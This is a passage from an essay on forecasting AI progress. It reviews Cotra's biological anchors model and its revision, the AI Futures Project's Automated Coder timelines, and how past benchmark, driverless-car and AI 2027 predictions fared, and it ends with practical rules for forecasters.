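| 32 seconds | 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP | About 20 million |
| 9 hours | 7 × 10³³ FLOP | About 20 billion |

GPT-3, OpenAI's largest language model in 2020, had taken about 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

Cotra also used very different starting points, or anchors. One was the computation a brain performs while a person grows up. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, a brain performs about 10²⁴ FLOP in thirty years (about 10⁹ seconds), only about three times the computation used to train GPT-3. Another was the vastly larger amount of computation done by all animal brains over the course of evolution. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains that she spread 90% of her confidence over the anchors and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them were much too low.

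She then estimated when somebody could afford these amounts. A dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020, and she expected this to double every two and a half years. She expected the most expensive training run to cost $1 billion by 2025, which would buy:

$1 billion × 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar = 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP

Better methods would also roughly halve the computation needed every two and a half years. By 2025, 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP would achieve as much as 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP with the methods of 2020. The middle row of the table requires about 4,400 times that amount, so in her model the goal was still many years away. Her median date was about 2050.

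In Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, called the method the best available guess but noted that it had little history behind it. The method assumes that computation is the main obstacle, but someone also has to find a way to give a machine trillions of useful examples, and buying processors doesn't solve that problem.

### Cotra's revision in 2022

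Two years later, in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her median for the arrival of transformative AI to about 2040. She gave it a 15% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 35% chance by 2036.

Her most important reason was that she had changed the goal. She had pictured a machine that could do almost everything a remote worker does, especially in science. She came to think that automating most of AI research would be enough, because the resulting systems would quickly help build better ones. Such a machine might not need to learn new skills as efficiently as a person, so it could train on short examples. In the table above, cutting the time per example from nine hours to 32 seconds reduces the computation by a factor of a thousand.

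She also found that she had underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020. Her corrections of 2.5, 2.5 and 1.5 multiply to a little over nine. This was a large error about something measurable, but it moves the date by only a few years because the available computation was growing so fast. At the rates of improvement she expected in price and methods alone, a ninefold gain takes about four years, and rising budgets shorten that.

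### How the inputs compare with events

Scott Alexander's blog post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) compared the model with what had happened since 2020. Cotra's forecasts of budgets and the price of computation had been close, which was impressive when few people expected billion-dollar training runs. Her large error was to assume that methods would become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, while Epoch AI later estimated 3.0 times.

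Cotra had relied mainly on Hernandez and Brown's finding that efficiency on AlexNet's task rose 44-fold in seven years, or by a factor of about 1.7 a year. She then lowered the figure, because researchers can directly improve their score on a narrow test but nobody could yet measure progress towards transformative AI. Alexander argues that AlexNet's task was also a misleading guide, because researchers had already made most of the easy improvements there, while the frontier had much more room for improvement. Cotra had written that she had spent less time on this part than on any other.

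Small yearly differences compound. Alexander reports that Cotra and her colleague Tom Davidson expected effective computation, which counts both more computing and better methods, to grow 3.6 times a year. Epoch's figures imply 10.7 times. At a steady rate, starting from GPT-3 in 2020, the amounts in the earlier table would arrive as follows:

| Requirement | At 3.6 times a year | At 10.7 times a year |
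|---|---|---|
| 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP | 13 years | 7 years |
| 7 × 10³³ FLOP | 19 years | 10 years |

Raising the requirement a thousandfold adds only three to five years. Cotra's median was later than any of these dates because she gave weight to much larger requirements and expected budgets to grow more slowly once they were very high. Alexander also cites John Crox, who put Epoch's numbers into Davidson's later version of the model and got a date of about 2030.

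Only Cotra's forecast of how fast the inputs would grow can be checked so far, and it was too cautious. Her estimate of the total computation can't be tested yet because nobody has built transformative AI. Part of the threefold yearly gain may also depend on scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the transformer, so it is hard to treat methods and computation as separate inputs.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute now called MIRI, had rejected the method in a 2021 essay. He thought a brain and a machine could use computation so differently that knowing the total for one would barely help in estimating the total for the other. He also expected someone to find a better approach before 2050, which would make the calculation irrelevant. Cotra's date would also be too late if existing methods worked sooner than she thought.

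Yudkowsky was probably right that 2050 was too late, but the new approach he expected is harder to identify. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* proposes test-time computation as a candidate, in which a model works on a problem for longer before answering. GPT-5 was much more capable than GPT-4 but probably took less than ten times as much training computation, while earlier generations had each taken about a hundred times as much as the one before. Alexander regards this as a change in the existing trend rather than a departure from it. His view seems more accurate, since the newer models still depend on large neural networks and a great deal of computation. However, training computation alone now understates the effort behind an answer.

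The same reply makes a good point about chains of rough guesses. If five factors are each typically wrong by a factor of two and the errors are independent, the product is typically wrong by a factor of 2^√5, or about 4.7, which is tolerable. But the calculation fails if one factor is a guess about something nobody understands. More than 90% of the brain computation in Cotra's evolution anchor belonged to nematodes, a group of tiny worms, and it is hard to see why their numbers should affect how much computation an intelligent machine needs. Alexander answers that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, so removing them barely changes the date, but this defends the date more than the reasoning behind it.

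David Schneider-Joseph raised a different problem in a comment quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*. Cotra had used examples such as dialysis machines and kidneys, or solar panels and leaves, to judge how machines compare with brains. These examples would have given much the same answer in 2000 or 2040, even though they were meant to help estimate how good AI methods were in 2020.

### Forecasts based on task length and research speed

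The AI Futures Project, a group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, used measurements of current AI systems instead of the comparison with brains. In its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), AI first automates coding, then automates the judgement researchers use to choose experiments, and finally speeds up its own improvement.

The first milestone is the Automated Coder. A company reaches it when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The model originally estimated the computation needed from METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured in skilled-human time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. In an August 2026 update, the AI Futures Project described two serious weaknesses in this method. Nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite horizon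 is enough. People also disagree about whether the horizon will grow at a steady percentage rate or faster, and this assumption can greatly change the predicted date.

The group now gives most weight to the amount by which AI speeds up coding. If programmers work twice as fast, the gain over working without AI is 2 − 1 = 1. Kokotajlo's median estimates are a speed-up of 2 today, a gain that doubles every five months, and a speed-up of 20 for an Automated Coder. The simple version of the model then gives:

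(20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1) = 19 times the present gain

19 times ≈ 4.25 doublings × 5 months ≈ 21 months

Counting from August 2026, the date is about May 2028. Changing one assumption at a time shows which of them have the most influence:

| Speed-up now | Gain doubles every | Speed-up needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2028 |
| 2 | 5 months | 100 | May 2029 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 20 | April 2030 |
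| 2 | 10 months | 20 | Early 2030 |

Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as something like a lower bound for the present speed-up. Using this value makes the present gain 25 times smaller but delays the result by less than two years. Making each doubling take twice as long delays it by almost as much.

The group also extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. Revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch's index of AI capabilities, but it also depends on prices and the share of computers used to serve customers. All three methods give similar dates for the Automated Coder, which is somewhat reassuring. However, the same people chose the assumptions for each method, and they admit they may have unconsciously favoured numbers that fitted their existing views.

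In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. His colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026). In August, the group reported that its forecasts had moved only slightly earlier since that update. Brendan Halstead, who had joined the group, gave a 60% chance of the Automated Coder by January 2030. His version of the model gave 70%, but he lowered the figure because he thought the model understated the uncertainty.

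These dates assume that nothing, such as a government slowdown, keeps AI from developing as fast as is technically possible. An Automated Coder is also a narrower goal than HLMI. The group separately forecasts when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It recently slowed the predicted progress toward that level because a company must train a new model before it can benefit from better methods. Lifland expects his dates to move later because of errors in the model that nobody has found yet. An earlier model gave December 2028 for a similar milestone when his own median was 2030, and he now thinks 2030 was the better estimate.

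Other forecasters have recently come to expect faster progress. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit laboratory, wrote in the laboratory's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* that he had raised his estimate of the chance that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. On 14 January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast AI's progress in software engineering for that year. By March she considered her forecasts much too conservative, as she wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026).

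Sarma and colleagues note that AI forecasting lacks resolved forecasts to check its methods against, and that no independent researchers have properly validated the most influential models. A model that assumes steady growth can fit several years of data and still fail to predict when growth will slow.

### Research effort supplied by AI

If AI speeds up research, it becomes one of the inputs to that research. Suppose 1,000 researchers work 1.7 times as fast with AI as without it. In a year they do work that would otherwise take 1,700 person-years, with computation supplying the additional 700.

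The highest figures come from the companies. In September 2025 Anthropic staff reported that AI typically sped up their coding by a factor of 1.25, and in April 2026 an internal survey found an average speed-up factor of 4. The gain over working without AI therefore rose twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, in about seven months, which implies a doubling time of about two months. The AI Futures Project corrects this to 3.5 months because the newer model was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend.

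Both surveys relied on employees' opinions, and no outsider audited them. They also aren't directly comparable, because the first covered about thirty of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool. The doubling time is still right if employees always exaggerate the gain by the same factor, but the real growth is slower if they have become more enthusiastic as the tools have improved. METR's follow-up trial, which probably understated the gain, found speed-ups of only about 1.04 to 1.2 times.

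Faster coding also does not speed up research by the same amount. If coding is a share *c* of the work and AI makes it *u* times faster, then:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − c + c ÷ u)

If coding is half of the work, doubling its speed makes the whole job 1.33 times as fast, and quadrupling it makes the job 1.6 times as fast. Even instant coding would only double the overall speed, because researchers still have to choose experiments, wait for the results and interpret them. Greenblatt's private estimate of the speed-up for all the labour in AI research was 1.7-fold, well below the fourfold speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported for coding. METR's estimate of a twofold acceleration at Anthropic is a more direct measure of the overall speed-up, but it is hard to check.

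AI therefore probably supplies a significant amount of research effort, but nobody outside the companies knows very precisely how much. Sarma and colleagues argue that the companies are best placed to track it and should agree on standard measurements, though competition gives them a reason to keep the figures private. They also suggest that planners abandon the assumptions behind long timelines if AI systems substantially automate more than half of AI research.

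### Why growth changes the cost of an error

Dividing the effort needed by the effort spent each year works only while spending is flat. When spending grows, each year contributes more than the one before. Let *S* be the yearly rate of effort at the start and *g* the continuous rate of growth, which is the natural logarithm of the yearly multiple. For fivefold growth, *g* is ln 5, or about 1.61. After *t* years the rate of effort is *S* × e^(gt), and the total by year *T* is:

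total effort = S × (e^(gT) − 1) ÷ g

Setting this equal to *E*, the effort the goal needs, and solving for *T* gives:

T = ln(1 + gE ÷ S) ÷ g

Suppose the planners think the goal needs ten times the first year's effort, but it really needs a thousand times as much:

| Growth in yearly effort | Planned time | Actual time | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 years | 1,000 years | 990 years |
| 10% a year | 7 years | 48 years | 41 years |
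| Doubling every year | 3 years | 9.4 years | 6.4 years |
| Fivefold every year | 1.8 years | 4.6 years | 2.8 years |

In every row, the planners underestimate the effort needed by a factor of 100. This multiplies the time by 100 if effort stays flat, but adds a roughly fixed number of years, close to ln 100 ÷ *g*, if effort grows fast. Someone who looked only at the dates in the last row would think the planners had been wrong by a factor of 2.6.

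The planners still underestimate the cost by a factor of a hundred. If spending starts at $1 billion a year, they budget $10 billion for work that costs $1 trillion. If spending grows fivefold each year, it reaches a rate of about $1.6 trillion a year by the end of the project, or around a twentieth of the US economy.

Few sponsors could keep that up. Suppose effort grows fivefold a year for two years and then stays level. After those two years, the project has used about 15 units of effort, where one unit is a year of work at the starting rate, and it continues at 25 units a year. The remaining 985 units take another 39 years, so the whole project takes about 41 years instead of 4.6. Misjudging how long growth will last can therefore put a forecast off by far more years than misjudging the size of the task.

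Better methods and AI that does research can both keep effective effort growing after budgets stop growing. But people or machines must keep finding improvements, which may become harder. Some inputs also have limits that money does not quickly remove. A reader of Cotra's 2022 update cited an estimate that only 3.2 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of public text were available, compared with the 22 trillion examples in her model. The limit turned out to be higher, since Meta trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens in 2024, but useful examples of long projects are much scarcer than text.

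The formula also assumes that each unit of effort always produces the same amount of progress. If the goal needs a discovery that will take ten years however much anyone spends, reaching it will take at least ten years, even for a laboratory that grows fivefold a year.

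## Whether the early errors bear on present forecasts

Nobody can yet score a forecast for general intelligence, but many narrower AI forecasts made since 2015 can now be checked. Whether people still expected too much too soon, as Simon and Papert did, depended on the subject. Forecasters have often underestimated progress on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems for comparing AI systems, while journalists and company executives expected driverless cars far too early.

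### Forecasts of benchmark scores

In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran a contest in which people with strong forecasting records predicted how well AI models would score on MMLU and MATH in June 2022. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and MATH has problems from contests for the best high-school students in the United States. The creators of MATH had reported that accuracy rose very slowly as models grew, and they expected substantial progress to require better algorithms.

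Planned Obsolescence reports that the forecasters expected a score of 13% on MATH and thought a score above 20% extremely unlikely, but the best model reached 50%. Steinhardt's own forecast had been even lower. He did much better the following year, when the results for both benchmarks fell near the middle of his ranges.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament, and its best forecasters' predictions were again too low. They and the experts predicted that the most expensive training run of 2030 would cost between $100 million and $180 million. Sam Altman later said that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, had cost more than $100 million. The institute reported in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert still substantially underestimates progress.

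Forecasts for 2025 were closer. Epoch AI reviewed the predictions of 421 people, half of whom expected HLMI by 2030. The table lists their median forecasts after the two from 2021.

| Benchmark and date | What it tests | Score when people made the forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, June 2022 | Academic and professional knowledge | 44% | 57% | 68% |
| MATH, June 2022 | Contest mathematics | About 7% | 13% | 50% |
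| RE-Bench, end of 2025 | Machine-learning research problems (human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | Repairs to real software | 55%, soon 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench, end of 2025 | Professional hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, end of 2025 | Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | Very hard mathematics | 2%, soon 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

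Two of the five forecasts for 2025 were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. The Cybench forecast missed partly because some people thought companies would hesitate to publish high hacking scores.

The website Metaculus ran a tournament with prize money on 111 questions about AI. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed the results when 69 of the questions had clear answers. Participants underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. These errors cancelled out, so the forecasts as a whole showed no bias.

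Prieto warns that some of the computing questions concerned supercomputers that do little AI work. But the forecasts were also too confident. When the participants expected too much, the outcome fell below the tenth percentile of their range more than half the time. With well-calibrated ranges, that would happen only one time in five.

### Forecasts of revenue and driverless cars

A benchmark score measures a program on problems someone has already collected. The forecasters in Epoch AI's review were less accurate about outcomes outside such tests. They expected the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion by the end of 2025, and it reached $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But even tripling the correct figure would have given a forecast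 of only $19.2 billion.

But they overestimated how many Americans would name computers or technology as the country's most important problem. Their median forecast was 2%, and the outcome was about 0.6%. They gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the chemical, biological and nuclear risk from its models to "high", which it did.

Driverless cars are the clearest recent case of expecting too much. The newspaper headlines and Elon Musk's promise below come from Mitchell. The roboticist Rodney Brooks collected the executives' forecasts and scored them in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks 2026).

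| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 2015, *The Guardian*: from 2020 you will be a "permanent backseat driver" | Most people still drive their own cars |
| 2016, *Business Insider*: 10 million self-driving cars on the road by 2020 | Waymo, the US leader, had about 4,000 in November 2026 |
| By 2017, company executives: 20 forecasts, of which 18 were due by the end of 2025 | None met, by Brooks's count |
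| 2019, Musk: over a million Teslas with full self-driving software within a year | Tesla's taxi service still had a safety monitor in the front seat in 2025 |

Brooks's count is strict because he does not accept cars that call on remote staff for help. A more lenient judge could give some companies partial credit for Waymo-style taxis. But the original promise was a car that people could own and send anywhere, and nobody sells one.

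Waymo's service has nonetheless grown quickly. Paid rides rose from 50,000 a week in May 2024 to 500,000 in March 2026, according to Oh, in *Waymo’s now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week*. That is a doubling every six or seven months. Sacra (2026), an investment-data site, reports a fleet of about 4,000 vehicles across 14 cities. If rides had kept growing at the same rate, they would have passed a million a week by November. FutureSearch (2026) reports that a spokesperson still said only "over half a million" that month, so growth has probably slowed, though the phrase could cover a much higher number.

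### The grading of AI 2027

In April 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which AI automates its own development during 2027. They included numbers so that they could check their predictions, and early in 2026 they concluded in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) that progress on the measurable ones was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

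Some of the individual predictions were:

- The best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain.
- OpenAI's annual rate of revenue would reach $18 billion. It reached about $20 billion.
- The leading company's valuation would reach $500 billion in June 2025. OpenAI's did so by October.

At 65% of the predicted pace, the scenario's events would take about 1.5 times as long (1 ÷ 0.65). The end of 2027 was 32 months away when the scenario appeared, so its final events would come after about 49 months, in mid-2029. Kokotajlo's group also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, and so moved the end of the scenario to mid-2030.

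The 65% depends on several choices. The group averaged over categories of prediction, but averaging over individual predictions gives 75%. Its members had also drawn one graph incorrectly. The length of coding task that AI could complete grew at 0.66 times the rate shown in that graph, but at 1.04 times the rate predicted by the model behind it.

The lowest mark was for how much AI speeds up research. One of the graders said in a reply on Second Thoughts that they had mainly lowered their estimate of the speed-up in early 2025, and had changed their view of its growth much less. A self-assessment that involves this many choices is only a rough guide. The group deserves credit for publishing forecasts that could be proved wrong, and for marking most of them as behind schedule.

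### The case for later dates

Mitchell argues that the old mistakes persist because they come from how people think about intelligence. Besides the first-step fallacy, she describes a tendency to assume that what is easy for people is easy for machines. People recognise a cup or walk through a crowd without noticing how, so they leave the difficulty of these tasks out of their estimates. As late as 2016, the AI researcher Andrew Ng wrote that almost any mental task a person can do in under a second could probably be automated soon.

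Names cause a similar error. If researchers call a benchmark a test of "reading comprehension", a high score seems to mean that the machine understands the text, although it may have found a shortcut in the questions. Mitchell also thinks researchers overlook how much human intelligence depends on having a body. She wrote in 2021 that the cycle of excitement and disappointment would probably continue. Such cycles usually ended with a collapse in funding, which had not happened by late 2026.

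In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks bases his case on deployment. He separates the time it takes to develop a research idea, generate excitement about it, deploy it widely and change an economy with it. He thinks that even software usually takes 20 years or more to spread, and that reshaping an economy takes over 50. He first heard a talk about a car driving itself on a German motorway in 1987. When a reader suggested that AI might shorten these periods, Brooks replied that people had made the same "this time is different" mistake about every earlier technology.

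Rodney Brooks has scored his own forecasts every year since January 2018, which few other sceptics have done. He correctly predicted that something new would dominate AI between 2023 and 2027, and that researchers had already published the main idea, but he did not foresee that it would be language models. His worst miss was predicting that no driverless taxi service would let passengers choose their pick-up and drop-off points in a major US city before 2032. By the end of 2024, he thought Waymo's service in San Francisco looked and felt like one.

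Brooks does not count that as a failure, because remote staff help the cars. But in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) accepted services with remote help when he judged another of his forecasts, that such services would not reach 50 large US cities before 2028. By that looser standard, he was right about the 50 cities, but the date he predicted for the taxis was about eight years too late.

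Most of his forecasts also have the form "no earlier than", so slow progress cannot prove them wrong. For instance, he predicted that electric cars would not reach 30% of US sales before 2027. He counts this as correct, although the share in 2025 was under 8.5% and he admits that he had been far too optimistic about electric cars.

Gary Marcus makes a different argument, that neural networks remain unreliable however large they become. In March 2022 he published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. A year later GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU, so the title was wrong as a forecast of benchmark scores. His complaint about false statements and poor reasoning has held up better, because newer models still make such errors. At the end of 2024 he bet Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, that AI would not manage eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks range from following the plot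 of a new film to writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code. Unlike Levy and McCarthy, the two wrote down their terms.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change the economy over decades, because organisations have to rearrange their work around it and safety rules slow its use where mistakes are dangerous. They give few dates, so their forecast is hard to disprove. The revenue figures for 2025 count somewhat against it, since customers paid for AI faster than even enthusiasts expected, although a company can buy a tool long before it reorganises its work.

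### The case against a correction

Muehlhauser found that most AI researchers had realised by the mid-1970s how hard general intelligence would be, and that in the 1980s older researchers warned younger colleagues against overclaiming. If present forecasters have already allowed for the early researchers' optimism, adjusting their forecasts for it again would make the predicted dates too late.

This argument works well for the researchers of 1980 but less well for forecasters today. Of the people in Epoch AI's review, 73% had some experience in AI, and four-fifths of those had five years or less. They can't have learned caution from failures they lived through. Their forecasts for 2025 were still fairly accurate, probably because they could extrapolate from recent scores.

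Those scores are the main difference from 1966, when nobody had measured how fast vision programs were improving. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, forecast in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that companies would invest $520 billion in AI infrastructure in 2026. Matthews (2026) reports in *The AI people have been right a lot* that spending was on course for $650 billion to $700 billion.

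As a journalist in 2015, Dylan Matthews dismissed worries about advanced AI. He now thinks he was wrong to assume that universities, banks and insurers would have noticed if a large change were coming. He also cites Cotra and the forecaster Peter Wildeford, whose predictions for 2025 were very accurate. Their record is useful evidence against ignoring them, but he chose them after seeing the results, and he works for a funder that shares their concerns. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rated three of Aschenbrenner's main predictions on track, one wrong, two open and two too early to judge. The deadline for his prediction of AGI by 2027 had not yet passed.

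Machines can also now do most of what the early researchers misjudged. They play chess better than any person, translate well between many languages, name objects in photographs and drive passengers through several cities. Anyone who cites the missed dates should also mention that the goals turned out to be possible. However, these successes don't show how much work general intelligence still requires. People could have made a similar, shorter list in 1997, when Deep Blue beat the world chess champion.

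### What forecasters know about the remaining effort

Forecasters today know the inputs to AI far better than forecasters did in 1966, but they do not know how much more of those inputs general intelligence will require. The estimates in Cotra's biological anchors report differed by many orders of magnitude.

Accurate forecasts a year ahead do not show that longer-range forecasts are sound. In 1969 McCarthy's group judged its next steps with toy blocks fairly well, but not the drive to the freeway. In Epoch AI's review, people who expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030 forecast faster gains on benchmarks than those who expected it later, yet the two groups were about equally accurate. Their accuracy for 2025 therefore does little to show whose date for HLMI is better.

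### Whether the last part costs most

Automated driving fits Bar-Hillel's view of the last fifth of a task. In 1995 a computer did 98% of the steering on a minivan trip, but a public taxi service with nobody at the wheel took another 25 years and much more money. Such a service still relies on people in rare situations. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's cars could treat a dark signal as a stop sign, but they sometimes sent requests for confirmation to remote staff. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, the requests piled up, and cars waiting for replies blocked junctions.

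Long tasks show why the last errors matter so much. Suppose a job has 100 steps and a single mistake ruins it. The chance of finishing is:

- with 99% reliability at each step: 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%
- with 99.9% reliability at each step: 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 90%

An observer could easily miss the improvement that makes the system useful, because it would raise the score on a test of single steps by less than one percentage point. Removing the last errors may take years, which optimists can overlook, but a system can then go quickly from failing most long jobs to finishing most of them, which sceptics may not expect.

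The last part of the work is not always slow. The best score on Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, rose from 35% to 82% in a year. A program can attempt such a puzzle thousands of times without hurting anyone, while failed attempts at driving can injure people. The last part seems to be slowest when rare situations matter, mistakes do serious harm and software cannot check the result. Much office work lies between hacking puzzles and driving, since a faulty draft does little harm but a faulty contract may do a great deal.

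### Which past cases to compare

Comparing present forecasts only with famous failures will always suggest a later date. A fairer comparison also includes forecasts that were about right, such as the one for ARPA's speech programme, and forecasts that were too cautious.

| Forecast | Time forecast | Time taken | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford's drive to the freeway (1969) | 5 years | About 41 years | 8 |
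| A computer as chess champion (1957) | 10 years | 40 years | 4 |
| Owning a car that drives itself anywhere (2015) | 5 years | More than 11 years | Over 2 |
| *AI 2027*, at its authors' estimated pace (2025) | 32 months | About 49 months | 1.5 |
| Speech from a 1,000-word vocabulary (1971) | 5 years | 5 years | 1 |
| 13% on MATH (2021) | About 1 year | Less than 1 year | Below 1 |

The two largest ratios include decades when the computing power available to an AI program barely grew. Underestimating the size of a task causes a shorter delay when effort grows fast, so applying a ratio of four or eight to a forecast made now would probably overcorrect, unless growth in spending and computing power stops.

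The driverless car is a better comparison. Its developers had neural networks, billions of dollars and long records of test miles, and they still missed their dates by years. Because a car is a physical machine that can kill people, it may be a poor guide to software that writes other software. The comparison is closer for HLMI, because a machine that does nearly all intellectual work must also handle rare situations and ones where mistakes do serious harm. The benchmark forecasts are a poor reference class for predicting HLMI, though they are a good one for next year's scores.

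### Practical rules

The cases suggest some habits for anyone who has to forecast AI or judge another person's forecast.

1. Write down what will count as success, including how much human help is allowed. Brooks and Waymo's passengers can look at the same taxi and disagree about whether it is driverless.
2. Forecast test scores, sales and changes in daily life separately. In 2025 the same people were nearly exact about FrontierMath, too low by almost half on revenue and about three times too high on public concern.
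3. Check the starting figure before extending a trend. Forecasters of AI revenue began from a number that was already out of date, and the *AI 2027* group later revised its estimate of how much AI had been helping researchers.
4. Work out several dates from different past cases. A five-year forecast becomes about eight years at the pace of *AI 2027*, and more than eleven with the driverless car's ratio. If a decision is sound for only one of these dates, it depends on the choice of comparison.
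5. Ask how the system performs on material its developers did not choose. The Georgetown-IBM translator did well in 1954 on sentences that its designers had prepared it for.
6. Include the cost of rare situations in the estimate. The staff who answer a taxi's questions during a power cut are part of the effort of replacing its driver.
7. Make the range wider than feels natural, in both directions. The 2021 contestants thought a MATH score above 20% was extremely unlikely, and the executives of 2017 left no room for a delay of eight years.
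8. Set a date for checking the forecast, and say in advance which result would change it. Lenat's team could explain a failed test of Cyc by saying that it was still too small.
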